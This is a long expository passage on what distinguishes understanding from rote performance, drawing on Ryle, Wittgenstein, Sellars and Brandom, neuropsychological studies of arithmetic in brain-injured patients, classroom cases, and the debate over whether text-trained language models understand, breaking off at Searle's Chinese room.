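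Ryle's distinction works well for extreme cases, but many cases fall in between. The girl who corrected the second table used sums she had learned by drill, and with enough practice she will know the seventeen times table by heart too.

Ryle described how an ability can become automatic, using the example of a boy learning chess. The boy starts by reciting the rules to himself. Later he follows them without thinking of them, and may even forget how to state them. Ryle still credited him with knowing the rules, because he makes permitted moves, avoids forbidden ones and protests when his opponent cheats. A person can therefore perform intelligently without consciously thinking about the rules. Similarly, the boy who was thinking about cricket when he answered a sum by rote may still be able to work it out, and whether he understands it depends on what he can do in general rather than on how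 he answered this time.

To separate intelligence from habit, Ryle needs a particular kind of change in performance, in which a pupil responds to criticism and copes with new conditions. Improvement alone is not enough, since a rat makes fewer mistakes each time it runs through a maze, and a behaviourist would call the result a habit. Pupils can meet Ryle's requirement to very different degrees. One might correct a wrong entry only when the teacher points to it, while another finds it unaided and a third explains how it probably got there. A teacher can rank these pupils without deciding exactly where habit ends.

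Ryle described minds in terms of what people could and would do, so readers have often taken him for a behaviourist. Julia Tanney, who wrote the introduction to the 2009 edition of Ryle's book, rejects this label, arguing that he was not trying to define mental words in terms of behaviour. Ryle also thought that describing someone's movements leaves out whether he is talking sense or gabbling, though he did not think the difference was a second, hidden activity. His account is still open to the objection Block raised with his lookup table, which for an hour could produce replies to criticism as sensible as any trained pupil's.

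### Wittgenstein's pupil

Ryle's examples assume that the teacher and the pupil agree about what counts as a correct next step. Wittgenstein asked what this agreement consists of. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), he described a pupil who has learned to write series of numbers on command. At the order "+2", the pupil writes every second number, and the teacher has tested him up to 1000. When the teacher asks him to continue past 1000, he writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012.

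The teacher tells the pupil to look at what he has done, but the pupil replies, "But I went on in the same way." Wittgenstein suggested that this pupil naturally takes "+2" as other people would take an order to add 2 up to 1000, 4 up to 2000 and 6 up to 3000. He compared him to someone who responds to pointing by looking from the fingertip towards the wrist. Repeating the examples would not help, because they fit the pupil's rule just as well as the teacher's.

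The same problem arises for any finite series of answers. In another of Wittgenstein's examples, one person writes 1, 5, 11, 19, 29 and another tries to find the rule. The number in the nth place is

n² + n − 1

so the sixth number should be 41. But the following rule produces the same first five numbers:

n² + n − 1 + (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)(n − 5)

The added product is zero in the first five places because one of its factors is always zero there. In the sixth place it is 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120, so this rule gives 161. Multiplying the product by a suitable constant would give any other sixth number. If the writer then puts down 41, one can multiply the product by (n − 6) so that the rules first differ in the seventh place. Each new answer eliminates some rules but leaves infinitely many that fit.

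In practice, a teacher can assume that the pupil is adding two, because children hardly ever react like the pupil in the example. But it is not obvious what makes this assumption true. The teacher might say that he already knew, when he gave the order, that the pupil should write 1002 after 1000. Wittgenstein accepted this, but denied that the teacher had thought of that step in advance, let alone of the step from 100034 to 100036. The teacher's claim means something like "if you had asked me then, I would have said 1002". Wittgenstein compared it to saying that one would have jumped into the water if someone had fallen in.

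### The feeling of understanding

Pupils often feel that they have suddenly understood something. Wittgenstein considered several explanations for why someone looking at the series 1, 5, 11, 19, 29 might exclaim "Now I can go on!" They may have thought of the right formula, noticed that the differences are 4, 6, 8 and 10, or simply felt "that's easy" and written the next number.

Wittgenstein did not think that an experience, such as a formula coming to mind, was the understanding itself. A formula could occur to someone who had no idea how to use it, and people sometimes think they understand a kind of calculation and then discover that they do not. He thought that when a formula comes to mind, the circumstances justify the person in saying "I can go on", such as having learned algebra and often used such formulas successfully. He advised his readers not to think of understanding as a mental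 process at all.

Wittgenstein's discussion of reading applies the same point to reciting. By "reading" he meant only saying written words aloud, whether or not the reader understands them. A man pretending to read Russian memorizes a sentence and says it while looking at the page. He probably feels that he is cheating. Wittgenstein argued that such feelings don't distinguish reading from reciting. He imagined giving a fluent reader a text he has never seen and a drug that makes him feel as if he were reciting from memory. If the reader gets the words right, it would be very odd to deny that he is reading just because of how it feels.

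Some cases fall between reciting and understanding. Wittgenstein suggested saying the numbers from 1 to 12 and then reading them from a watch dial, and asked what one did the second time to make it reading. There may also be no first word that a beginner really read. As a pupil gets more words right, the teacher eventually says that he can read, but it may be senseless to ask whether he was already reading when he got a particular early word right. Likewise, a teacher may be certain that a child understands multiplication in June and did not in January, even if the child didn't start understanding it on any particular day.

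### Two readings of the problem about rules

Wittgenstein summed up the difficulty as a paradox. No rule could determine what anyone should do, because any action would fit the rule under some interpretation. Readers disagree about whether he accepted this conclusion.

The American philosopher Saul Kripke gave the best-known sceptical reading in 1982. He imagined someone who has only added numbers below 57 and now works out that 68 + 57 is 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant an operation that gives the ordinary sum for numbers below 57 and 5 for everything else. Nothing she has said or thought rules this out. In Kripke's version, no fact about her alone makes 125 the answer that fits what she meant. Other people say she means addition because her answers agree with theirs. On this reading, an examiner who says a pupil understands addition is accepting her as someone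 whose sums others can rely on, not describing a further fact about her mind.

A non-sceptical reading starts from Wittgenstein's next remark, that the paradox rests on a misunderstanding. If people had to interpret a rule before they could follow it, they would also have to interpret the interpretation, and so on endlessly. But he said there is a way of grasping a rule that is not an interpretation, and that it shows in what people call obeying the rule or going against it in actual cases. Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker emphasised this in their criticism of Kripke. On this kind of reading, it can be a plain fact that a pupil is adding two, provided the fact includes more than what is in the pupil's head at that moment. This reading fits the text better, since Wittgenstein would hardly have accepted a conclusion that he said rested on a misunderstanding. Kripke's puzzle is still worth answering,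 even if it is not Wittgenstein's.

On either reading, Wittgenstein thought that following a signpost takes more than habit, though some of his remarks may seem to bring habit back. He said that if asked how he knows how to continue a pattern, he will soon run out of reasons and then act without them. He also said that people follow a signpost because they have learned to react to it in a particular way. But he added that this explains only how they came to react as they do. To follow a signpost, a person must also live where signposts are regularly used, which he called a custom.

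A custom is more than a habit that many people share, because people who share a custom also teach it, correct one another and accept correction. They distinguish someone who follows a rule from someone who only thinks he does. A drilled reaction alone provides no basis for that distinction. A pupil who has acquired the habit of writing 1004 after 1000 performs it perfectly whenever he writes 1004. His answer is a mistake only because he was trying to do what people call adding two.

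### Whether a calculating machine calculates

Much of Wittgenstein's later work on mathematics was collected in *Remarks on the Foundations of Mathematics*, first published in 1956 (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Ludwig Wittgenstein*). In that book he also asks whether a calculating machine calculates. He imagines a machine that came into existence by accident and gives the product of 25 and 20 when an animal walks over its keys. He was inclined to say that this is not yet mathematics, because it is essential to mathematical signs that people also use them outside mathematics, or "in mufti" (in plain clothes). Nobody uses the accidental machine's 500 for anything, whereas a shopkeeper who works out that 25 boxes of 20 candles contain 500 candles can use the number to fill an order, and a customer can complain if there are only 480.

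The remark is less helpful about an ordinary office machine, because people use its results. That use could mean that the machine calculates, or that people calculate with its help, as they might with an abacus. Wittgenstein's example supports only the weaker claim that the right number and the right gears are not enough for calculation.

Raleigh, in *Wittgenstein's Remarks on Technology and Mental Mechanisms*, explains why looking inside a machine would not settle whether it understands its answers. One of Wittgenstein's favourite examples was the pianola, a mechanical piano that plays from a roll of paper with holes. A pianola in bad condition may produce hisses and bangs, but we can call these the wrong sounds only if we already know what the holes are supposed to mean. If a calculator with a worn gear displays 56 for 6 × 9, a physicist could correctly describe the movement of every part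 without mentioning a mistake. The display is a mistake only because the machine's makers or users want multiplication. Raleigh does not conclude that mechanical theories of the mind are false, and he finds Wittgenstein's attitude to them ambivalent. Wittgenstein also did not think that a mysterious inner process had to accompany the signs. Nyiri, in *Wittgenstein and the Problem of Machine Consciousness*, quotes his notebook entry from June 1930 that reads "Thinking is the use of symbols".

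### The parrot and the reasons for an answer

The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars thought that giving reasons is the use of symbols that matters most for knowledge. In 1956, he claimed that to call a state knowing is to place it "in the logical space of reasons", where people justify what they say. Robert Brandom (2026) quotes this claim in *On the Way to a Pragmatist Theory of the Categories*, and he has developed it into a theory of what words mean.

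In *Semantic Inferentialism and Logical Expressivism*, Brandom compares a person who reports that something is red with a parrot that has learned to say "That's red" whenever it sees red things. The parrot may be as reliable as the person. But a thermostat that turns on the heating at 60 degrees is reliable too, and even a piece of iron sorts its surroundings by rusting in some and not in others. Brandom finds it uninformative to say that the person is aware of what the words mean and the parrot is not, unless someone explains what such awareness involves.

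He explains, following Sellars, that the person can use "That's red" in reasoning. The person treats it as following from "That's scarlet", as implying "That's coloured", and as incompatible with "That's green". The parrot does none of this, so it has a reliable response but not the concept of red. *Overcoming a Dualism of Concepts and Causes* describes observation, on Sellars's account, as combining the ability to tell different stimuli apart with the ability to take up a position in the exchange of reasons. The parrot has only the first ability.

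One can apply the same test to a child who says "six times nine is fifty-four":

- **What follows from it:** six nine-metre cables laid end to end reach 54 metres, 54 sweets shared among nine children gives them six each, and seven nines are 63.
- **What is incompatible with it:** six nines are 56, or 50 chairs are enough to fill six rows of nine.
- **What would justify it:** adding up six nines, taking six from sixty, or finding it in a reliable printed table.

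A child who only recites the times table might say "fifty-four" and then agree that 50 chairs are enough. This would suggest that the child is not yet making a claim about quantities. But few people could list everything that follows from a claim, and Brandom requires only that someone master some of these connections, without saying how many. Requiring only some seems reasonable, since a child can understand a product well enough to share sweets without knowing that it shows 54 is not prime.

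The kind of reason also matters, because someone can justify an answer without understanding its subject. A boy who says "it must be fifty-four, because it's in the book and the book is usually right" has given a good reason, but it shows more about his understanding of books than of multiplication.

Brandom does not require the child to know any formal logic. He follows Sellars in holding that "It is raining, therefore the streets will be wet" can be a good inference as it stands, because of what the words mean. Others would say that the speaker silently relies on a further premise, "If it is raining, the streets will be wet". On Sellars's view, a seven-year-old can also go straight from "six rows of nine chairs" to "fifty-four chairs", and doing so is part of understanding multiplication.

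### Animals and infants

According to Brandom, Sellars held that grasping a concept means mastering the use of a word. If so, creatures that cannot speak have no concepts, which is an unwelcome consequence. A dog that recognises its owner would have no concept of its owner, and a baby that recognises its mother would have no concept of her. Köhler's chimpanzee Sultan would have no concept of a stick, although he seems to have foreseen the result of joining two.

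Brandom (2018) accepts much of this but distinguishes sentience, which people share with many animals that have no language, from sapience, which depends on the role something plays in reasoning. On his view, a dog can see and feel as well as its owner without making claims. The distinction avoids the absurd conclusion that animals are no more than thermostats, but it does not adequately describe Sultan, whose behaviour looked more like solving a problem than merely seeing or feeling.

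Infants raise a further difficulty because they start with no concepts and have to acquire them. Brandom holds that nobody can have just one concept, since having any concept involves connecting it with others. On this view, a child's first word cannot express a concept on its own. Before crediting Russell's son with the concept of a triangle, Brandom would want to know whether the boy also took a triangle to have corners and not to be a circle. The most natural reply is that children acquire these connections gradually and together, so there is no first concept, just as there need be no first word that Wittgenstein's beginner really read.

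These objections weaken Sellars's general claim about concepts more than his test for the schoolchild. It may well be a mistake to require a chimpanzee to use words before crediting it with a concept. But someone who says a sentence about six and nine has already used words, and it is fair to ask what else the speaker can do with them.

### Whether inference is another verbal habit

A behaviourist can reply that people learn to draw inferences the same way they learn to answer questions. A trainer could teach the parrot to say "That's coloured" after "That's red", and to answer "No!" to "That's green". Ryle imagined a parrot that says "Socrates is mortal" just after someone states premises from which it follows. Schools also drill children to go from "six nines are fifty-four" to "nine sixes are fifty-four" and "fifty-four divided by nine is six". A pupil could pass much of Sellars's test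 by memorising more responses of this kind.

In a passage that Brandom quotes, Sellars lists six views about inferences like the one from rain to wet streets. The last is that they are only associations that imitate inference, disguised by "stolen 'therefores'". Sellars preferred the first view, that such inferences are essential to what words mean. He may be right about language as a whole, but a teacher could not use his view to tell whether a particular pupil is inferring or reciting.

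A better reply is that a pupil can combine premises. A pupil who accepts 1,000 claims has 499,500 pairs of them to reason from, not counting larger combinations. Many of these pairs yield no new conclusion, but no teacher could drill the pupil on all the others. Suppose a girl learns that the hall has six rows of nine chairs and that 60 parents are coming, and says that six of them will have to stand. She has very probably never practised that particular step. If the behaviourist calls this a general habit of drawing correct conclusions, the word "habit" is again too loose to explain anything.

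The behaviourist is still right that reasoning cannot rest on reasons all the way down. In a Lewis Carroll story that Brandom mentions, a tortoise accepts the premises of an argument but not the conclusion. Achilles adds a premise saying that if the others are true, the conclusion must be true. The tortoise accepts that too, but asks for another premise to justify the new step, and so on for ever. Similarly, if a pupil believed that there were six rows of nine chairs and that six nines are fifty-four, but could not see that there were fifty-four chairs, another rule would not help. At some point people have to make the step without another reason, which is close to what Wittgenstein said about continuing a pattern. Reasoning therefore depends on a trained readiness to go on in certain ways.

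### Where the three accounts differ

Ryle, Wittgenstein and Sellars all held that people show understanding through further performances that no teacher could list in advance. They disagreed about which performances are needed and what makes them correct. A boy who does not speak might lay out six rows of nine counters, take away a row when the teacher holds up five fingers, and notice and replace a counter that another child has removed.

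Ryle would probably say that the boy understands a good deal about multiplication, since Ryle thought that someone could know how to play chess without being able to state its rules. It would be enough for him that the boy adapts to new tasks and corrects mistakes. Wittgenstein would probably agree, but add that the boy's actions count as multiplying only because they belong to a custom of counting and calculating. Without that custom, fifty-four would just be the number of counters he happened to put down. Sellars would credit the boy with telling the arrangements apart, but not with grasping the concept of multiplication until he could use words to give and ask for reasons. That requirement seems too strict for this boy, who has already corrected someone else's mistake, but much fairer for a pupil whose only evidence of understanding is a spoken "fifty-four".

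## What studies of pupils and brain-injured patients show

The behaviourists assumed that a child who answers "fifty-four" to six times nine is completing a string of words, and many of their critics did not dispute this for sums that simple. Psychologists have since tested the assumption on schoolchildren, students and stroke patients. They have found that "six nines are fifty-four" is probably, in large part, a verbal memory, and that people can lose either such memories or their grasp of numbers while keeping the other.

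### Digits, words and quantities

The most influential theory in this field is the triple-code model, which the French neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Laurent Cohen developed in the 1990s. Dehaene (2002), in *Verbal and Nonverbal Representations of Numbers in the Human Brain*, describes three forms in which people represent numbers:

- as digits, such as 54, which they use for long written sums and for telling odd numbers from even ones;
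- as words, such as "fifty-four", which they also use for arithmetic they have learned by rote;
- as quantities, rather like positions on a line, where 9 is close to 10 and a long way from 2.

The evidence for the third form comes from how long people take to compare numbers. They take longer to say that 9 is larger than 8 than to say that 9 is larger than 5. They also take longer to judge that 59 is smaller than 65 than to judge that 51 is, although the first digit is enough to decide in both cases. This makes sense if they turn the digits into amounts, because close amounts are harder to tell apart, but it would be odd if they were only comparing symbols.

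According to the model, people can do simple arithmetic in two ways. They can turn 6 × 9 into the words "six times nine" and recall the rest of the phrase, as they would a line of a nursery rhyme. Or they can turn the digits into quantities, work out the result, and then put it into words. Schools drill children in the multiplication table but seldom in subtraction, so most people should use verbal memory for 6 × 9 and quantities for 15 − 6. Addition should fall in between, since people remember some sums and work out others, for example by treating 6 + 5 as 6 + 4 + 1. If this is right, the behaviourists' account is fairly accurate for 6 × 9, but it would have been wrong if they had asked the two schoolchildren to subtract 6 from 15.

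Two patients who could no longer read words after a stroke, and who often misread digits too, show how closely an answer can depend on the words used for a problem. Such a patient may read 2 × 3 aloud as "two times five" and answer "ten", which is correct for the numbers he said. Both patients calculated perfectly when someone read the problems to them. But they still understood the digits they misread. Dehaene reports that they pointed to the larger number in all 44 pairs, although they misread about nine in ten of the same pairs aloud.

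### Two patients with opposite losses

In 1997, Dehaene and Cohen described two patients who fitted the model's two routes. One, called BOO, had a stroke deep in the left side of the brain and could no longer recall facts such as 3 × 3. BOO had also lost much of the alphabet, nursery rhymes and prayers, but could still say which of two numbers was larger and which numbers were close together, and do simple additions and subtractions. The loss of the prayers is the most telling detail, because all they share with arithmetic is that people learn both by repeating them.

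The other patient, MAR, could read numbers aloud, write them to dictation and count. He still knew that two and two are four and that three threes are nine. But he had great trouble with quantities:

| Task | MAR's errors | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the larger of two numbers | 16% | |
| Simple subtraction | 75% | 3 − 1 = 3; 6 − 3 = 7 |
| Finding the number halfway between two others | 78% | 3 is halfway between 4 and 8 |

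MAR still understood what "halfway" means, since he did quite well at finding the midpoint between two letters, two days of the week or two notes of the scale. His difficulty was specific to numbers.

Neither case would prove much alone. If BOO were the only such patient, one could say that multiplication is harder than subtraction and that any brain damage affects the harder task first. MAR's case rules this out because he found subtraction harder. Lemer (2003) says this double pattern is often observed and lists several other reports of it.

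MAR comes close to being the pupil whom the behaviourists described, since he would have got full marks from an examiner who asked only for three times three. But unlike a child who is still learning arithmetic, he presumably understood numbers before his illness, and losing a skill is not the same as failing to acquire it. *Developmental Dyscalculia in Relation to Individual Differences in Mathematical Abilities* includes Annette Karmiloff-Smith's argument that a disorder of development makes sense only in the context of development. MAR's case shows that a person can keep the right words after losing the understanding, but not that a child could learn the words without ever understanding them.

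### A patient whose fingers were right

An examiner who judges only spoken answers can also underestimate what a person knows. *Language and calculation within the parietal lobe* (Cohen, Dehaene and colleagues, 2000) describes ATH, a 55-year-old woman with aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain damage. When asked 23 questions with numerical answers, she said the wrong number for nine of them but produced the right digits for all nine. For example, when asked how many eggs are in a dozen, she said "sixteen" while writing 12.

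They then gave her sets of 36 simple problems, using the same pairs of numbers for each operation. In one version she heard the problems and answered aloud, and in the other she saw digits and wrote digits.

| Operation | Wrong answers, spoken | Wrong answers, written |
|---|---|---|
| Subtraction | 3 of 36 | 1 of 36 |
| Addition | 12 of 36 | 1 of 36 |
| Multiplication | 27 of 36 | 17 of 36 |
| Division | not tested | 22 of 36 |

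Products are usually longer numbers than differences, so ATH might have failed at multiplication only because the answers were harder to produce. Cohen and colleagues checked this by giving her written subtractions whose answers were the same numbers as the products. She made one mistake in 36 problems.

ATH's gestures were often more accurate than her speech. For 8 + 5 she said "fourteen" while tracing 13 with her finger. For 9 − 1 she drew an 8 at once, then had to count aloud from one to eight to find the word. She had already drawn the answer before she counted, so she had not reached it by counting. She evidently knew what 9 − 1 was, although she had lost many of the verbal habits that behaviourists took examinations to detect.

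When multiplying, she often said she was guessing, and once she gave "thirty" as a wrong answer to four of six problems. Yet her wrong answers tended to be larger when the correct product was larger. She apparently retained a rough idea of how big the answer should be after losing the words for it.

### Whether people store the table only as words

The American psychologist Michael McCloskey and his colleagues proposed a rival theory, in which people solve all arithmetic problems using one abstract representation of what numbers mean, with a separate process for each operation. Damage to the multiplication process would then impair multiplication but not the other operations, whether or not the patient had also forgotten any prayers. Cohen and colleagues objected that this theory fits any combination of losses and so doesn't predict any particular one. They made a riskier prediction from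 their own theory, that no patient should lose addition while keeping both multiplication and subtraction, because in their theory addition has no route of its own.

Later cases went against the triple-code model. *The componential nature of arithmetical cognition* (Dowker, 2023) reviews a report of three patients, one with a specific impairment in simple addition, one in subtraction and one in multiplication. It also mentions a patient who had trouble with multiplication but could still divide. Many psychologists had supposed that people divide by recalling the multiplication table. Defenders of the model can answer that people differ in which sums they have memorised, and Cohen and colleagues did allow that some people learn some subtractions by rote. But the more freely defenders use this answer, the less the model predicts, and they had made the same complaint about McCloskey's theory.

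The location of BOO's brain damage is also a problem for the model, which links memory for the multiplication table to language areas on the left side of the brain and to a neighbouring region called the angular gyrus. *A neural disconnection hypothesis on impaired numerical processing* (Klein, Moeller and Willmes, 2013) points out that her stroke spared all of these areas. It suggests that the stroke cut the fibres connecting them, so that the stored facts were intact but could not be retrieved. This conclusion is based on a re-examination of old scans, and the paper says that it needs new studies. *Single-digit arithmetic processing* (Mihulowicz, Willmes and colleagues, 2014) provides some independent support for the model's broader division. Among 45 people who had recently had strokes, it linked trouble with multiplication and addition to different parts of the brain from trouble with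 subtraction.

Experiments on healthy people avoid the uncertainties of brain damage. In a 2002 experiment, people did mental arithmetic while repeating a nonsense word. Their multiplication suffered but their subtraction did not, as one would expect if only multiplication relied on words. But they had to produce the answers, so the repetition might have interfered with producing the words rather than with memory.

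Moeller, Klein and colleagues (2011), in *Representation of Multiplication Facts*, tested students' memory of multiplication tables without asking them to multiply. They showed twelve students at the University of Dundee three numbers at a time, such as 21, 24 and 27, and asked whether the middle one was exactly halfway between the others. The students were faster when all three numbers came from the same multiplication table, taking about 2.49 seconds instead of 2.67. They seem to have recognised the numbers from the table without trying to. The researchers then had them say "pataka" continuously during the task, at about three syllables a second. If people store the table partly as words, this should reduce the advantage of the table numbers. It did, by about 110 milliseconds after the researchers allowed for the general effect of talking.

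This evidence is modest. Only twelve people took part, and most of the change was an unexpected speed-up. While talking, the students were just 19 milliseconds slower on the table numbers, which could easily be chance, but 93 milliseconds faster on the other numbers. Interference with verbal memory does not explain the speed-up. Moeller and colleagues suggest that the rhythm helped the students step from one number to the next, but acknowledge that this is speculation. The table numbers also kept their advantage during the chanting, so they claim only that the storage is "at least partially" verbal.

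The results of a larger study of patients fit neither of two simple theories about how people remember the multiplication table. In *Patterns of linguistic and numerical performance in aphasia* (2015), Rath, Domahs and colleagues tested 60 people with aphasia after a stroke. Each patient saw a simple multiplication, the name of a European country or the surname of a famous person, and pointed to the right product, capital or first name among four choices. If people remember the table as they remember a rhyme, patients should have done about as badly on products as on first names, which they were assumed to retrieve by sound. The psychologist Mark Ashcraft had proposed instead that the table belongs to a network of general knowledge, which would mean that patients' performance on products should have resembled their performance on capitals.

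On average the patients did about equally well on all three, with 87 to 90 per cent correct, but individuals differed widely. Nineteen patients were markedly worse at products than at both capitals and first names, and three were markedly better. The nineteen were also worse than other patients at subtraction and written calculation, and gave up on multiplications more often. Rath and colleagues suspected that these patients had lost their sense of quantity, or the methods of calculation that other people use when memory fails. If so, people who seem to be reciting the multiplication table may often be mixing recall with a little arithmetic.

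The scores would probably have been lower if the patients had had to speak. Moeller and colleagues retell the case of a man described by doctors in 1969. When given 4 + 5, he said "eight", wrote 5, and chose 9 from a list. An examiner could have reached a different verdict on him depending on whether he had to say, write or choose the answer.

### Mistakes in the multiplication table

Ordinary adults also make mistakes in the multiplication table, especially when they hurry. The psychologists Jamie Campbell and David Graham found in *Mental Multiplication Skill* (1985) that about four-fifths of adults' wrong answers were correct answers to another problem that shared one of the numbers. Most of the other errors were also products from the table. Someone who gets six nines wrong is likely to say 48 (six eights) or 63 (seven nines). Hardly anyone says 53, which is only one away from the right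 answer but isn't in the table.

Careless estimating would produce a very different pattern. Only 31 of the 78 whole numbers from 4 to 81 are products of two numbers from 2 to 9, so a person who gave random wrong answers within that range would give one of these products about 40 per cent of the time.

The errors suggest that people do not store each fact as a separate sentence, since forgetting a sentence would more naturally leave the speaker with nothing to say. Instead, "six" and "nine" each seem to bring several products to mind, which compete, and the speaker sometimes gives the wrong one. People usually confuse neighbours, such as six eights and six nines. This could be because eight and nine are close in size, which fits the view that people know quantities, or because children recite the two lines one after the other, which fits the view that they know only words.

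Russell's second child made a less common mistake, answering fifty-six for six times nine. Fifty-six is in neither the six nor the nine times table. But it is seven times eight, and each of those numbers is one away from a number in the question. It also begins with the same word as the right answer, fifty-four. Fifty-three would have been closer to fifty-four, but weaker evidence that the child had learned the table.

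### Arithmetic without grammar

Some people lose their grammar but keep their arithmetic, which should not happen if arithmetic as a whole is a set of language habits. In *Agrammatic but Numerate* (2005), Rosemary Varley and colleagues tested three men with extensive damage to the language areas of the brain. When a sentence would still make sense with its subject and object swapped, the men could not reliably tell who had done what to whom. They had lost the sensitivity to word order that Russell doubted association could explain. Yet they could tell 5 − 12 from 12 − 5. They also solved problems in which brackets change the order of the steps, such as 5 × (6 + 2), which is 40, whereas 5 × 6 + 2 is 32.

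A habit with written symbols rather than words, which a behaviourist might propose, could explain correct answers to familiar sums, but not to unfamiliar expressions with brackets, where the person has to see how the parts fit together. A more serious limitation of this evidence is that all three men had learned arithmetic while they could still speak. Their success shows that an adult can calculate without a working grammar, but leaves open whether a child could learn to calculate without one.

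Cappelletti (2005) followed a patient whose progressive illness damaged much more than grammar. It severely impaired knowledge of most other concepts but left the concepts of arithmetic largely intact. As the illness advanced, the patient's performance on multiplication diverged from performance on the other operations, especially in the step-by-step procedures for longer calculations. The patients in these studies knew a good deal about numbers that they would have had great difficulty putting into words.

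### How practice turns working out into remembering

The same person can calculate the answer to a question one week and remember it the next. In a 2003 experiment that Klein and colleagues describe, adults practised hard multiplications such as 17 × 26 for five days, then solved both practised and new ones in a brain scanner. The angular gyrus was more active during the practised multiplications, while frontal areas and a region that researchers associate with handling quantities were more active during the new ones. The researchers concluded that practice had moved people from calculating to remembering, although brain activity is only indirect evidence of the method a person uses.

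Drill can also restore multiplication facts lost after brain damage. Klein and colleagues report on WT, a 49-year-old former post-office clerk who had severe difficulty with these facts after a brain haemorrhage. He practised twice a day for four weeks and improved dramatically. Afterwards the angular gyrus on the undamaged right side of his brain was more active, and they think it may have taken over the work of the damaged side.

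One person can work out that 17 × 26 is 442, while another gives the same answer after practising it all week. The second person may understand multiplication just as well as the first.

### Pupils with uneven skills

Healthy children can be nearly as uneven as patients. Dowker gave 80 four-year-olds number tasks that included tests of whether they could count objects properly and whether they understood that the last number counted tells how many there are. A child who understands this will count out the objects when asked for a certain number of them, instead of just grabbing some. Of the proficient counters, 22 per cent grabbed. They could say "one, two, three, four, five" while pointing correctly at five objects, but did not use this to hand over five. Conversely, 41 per cent of the poorer counters did count the objects out.

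Dowker found the same with older pupils. She tested 291 primary school children on adding, on estimating answers, and on using one sum to work out another. Children who did well on one of these usually did well on the others, but at every age and level some did well on one and badly on another, in every combination. She also describes a university student with a top grade in A-level mathematics who scored extremely well on a set of arithmetic tests but got zero on subtraction with borrowing.

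Teachers can usually rely on bare answers because arithmetic skills tend to go together. In most classes, the children who know their tables can generally use them too, so a right answer is reasonable evidence of more than a language habit. How good that evidence is depends on how the children have learned. The skills were less closely related among 204 children whose schools had identified them as having difficulty with arithmetic. In this group, Dowker found that the ability to estimate an answer was almost no guide to the ability to derive one sum from another. A teacher who asks only one kind of question is most likely to misjudge these children, whom she most needs to judge correctly.

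### Benny's rules

Teaching can also reward correct answers without requiring understanding. Stanley Erlwanger's *Benny's Conception of Rules and Answers in IPI Mathematics* (1973) describes interviews with Benny, a twelve-year-old American boy who was learning from a programme of individual workbooks and tests. A pupil who got about 80 per cent on a test could go on to the next unit. Benny was making good progress, and his teacher considered him one of her best pupils in mathematics.

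When Erlwanger asked Benny to write fractions as decimals, Benny added the top number to the bottom number and put in a decimal point. He turned 2/10 into 1.2 and 5/10 into 1.5. By the same rule, 4/11 and 11/4 both came to 1.5, which did not trouble him. He multiplied 0.7 by 0.5 correctly and got 0.35, because he had learned to count the decimal places in the question and put the same number of places in the answer. He then used this rule to add 0.3 and 0.4, and got 0.07.

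Benny could state the rule he was using, so he was not guessing. He could also apply his rules to fractions he had never seen, so he was not merely reciting. Many of his answers were marked wrong, which is criticism that Ryle might have expected to correct him, but the marker compared the answers with a key. Benny knew that the key accepted only one way of writing an answer when several were correct, and he concluded that his own answers were probably right too, but written in a different form. So he tried other forms until one matched. He came to think of mathematics as a collection of rules that somebody had invented and that need not agree with one another.

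Benny is only one pupil, and Erlwanger chose his case because it was striking. Still, it shows that a pupil can pass test after test without either understanding the subject or memorising the answers. Benny used a set of general rules that happened to give the right result often enough. Erlwanger discovered these rules, which nobody had noticed from Benny's marks, by asking him how he had got his answers and then giving him a fraction that his rule would get wrong.

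### Physics students and the truck

In 1992, the American physicist David Hestenes and two colleagues published the Force Concept Inventory, a multiple-choice test about motion and forces that requires no calculation. In one question, a heavy truck collides head-on with a small car, and students have to say which exerts the greater force on the other. Nearly every physics student can recite Newton's third law, which implies that the forces are equal, but many choose the truck. The wrong options on the test are mostly beliefs that students commonly hold, so a wrong answer also gives the teacher some idea of what the student thinks.

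The Harvard physicist Eric Mazur was sure his students would find the test too easy. One of them asked him whether to answer according to what he had taught her or how she thought about these things. Mazur later set two questions about electric circuits in the same exam. His students averaged about seven marks out of ten for calculating a current and a voltage, but only about five for saying what would happen to some light bulbs when a switch was closed. Physicists find the bulb question much easier. The students had practised the calculation, and they could do it by choosing the right equations and solving them.

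The largest early comparison came from Richard Hake in 1998. He collected results from 6,542 students on 62 introductory courses, most of whom had taken the Force Concept Inventory before and after the course. Since some classes started with higher scores than others, he measured what share of the possible improvement each class had made:

gain = (score after − score before) ÷ (100 − score before)

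The average gain was 0.23 on 14 courses taught mainly by lectures and set problems, and 0.48 on 48 courses where students regularly discussed questions and got immediate feedback. A class that began with 40 per cent would have finished with about 54 per cent after a typical traditional course and about 69 per cent after a typical discussion course. Hake did not assign students to courses at random, and teachers who were proud of their results may have been more likely to submit them, so the difference between the methods could be smaller than it looks. These weaknesses less easily explain the low gain on the traditional courses, where after a term the average class had made less than a quarter of the possible improvement on questions about what the equations mean.

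## Whether a system trained only on text knows what its words are about

In *My Philosophical Development*, Russell complained that formalists in arithmetic give rules for doing sums but forget that people have to use numbers in counting. Someone could follow such rules perfectly, writing "54" after "6 × 9 =" every time, without any idea that the marks had something to do with counting things, such as six rows of nine chairs. Russell thought that some philosophers made the same mistake about language when they treated truth as following rules rather than agreeing with the facts. He allowed that truth in mathematics might be an exception, so his complaint about the formalists concerns what sums are for, not what makes them true.

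This complaint would apply even to a model whose answers were all true. A physics student who can solve the equations for a circuit, but can't say what the bulbs will do, has at least seen a light bulb, whereas a language model trained only on text has encountered nothing else. People who read its answers may know what they mean, but the words may not refer to anything for the model itself.

*The debate over understanding in AI's large language models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2023) reports a 2022 survey that asked 480 researchers whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language "in some nontrivial sense". Fifty-one per cent said it could, and 49 per cent said it could not.

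### The Chinese room

The best-known argument against such understanding is older than language models of this kind. *Minds, brains, and programs*, by the American philosopher John Searle (1980), criticised claims about programs that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale had written to answer questions about simple stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burnt and storms out without paying. People can infer that he did not eat it, although the story does not say so. Schank's programs could answer such questions because they contained general information about restaurants, and some enthusiasts concluded that the programs literally understood the stories.

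Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with several batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. The rules tell him which symbols to hand out in response to which others, and he recognises the symbols only by their shapes. He does not know that the people outside call one batch a story, another batch questions, and the symbols he hands back answers. In time his answers become as good as a native speaker's. He also answers questions about English stories, and to someone outside, both sets of answers look equally good, but he understands only the English.

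His argument has four premises:

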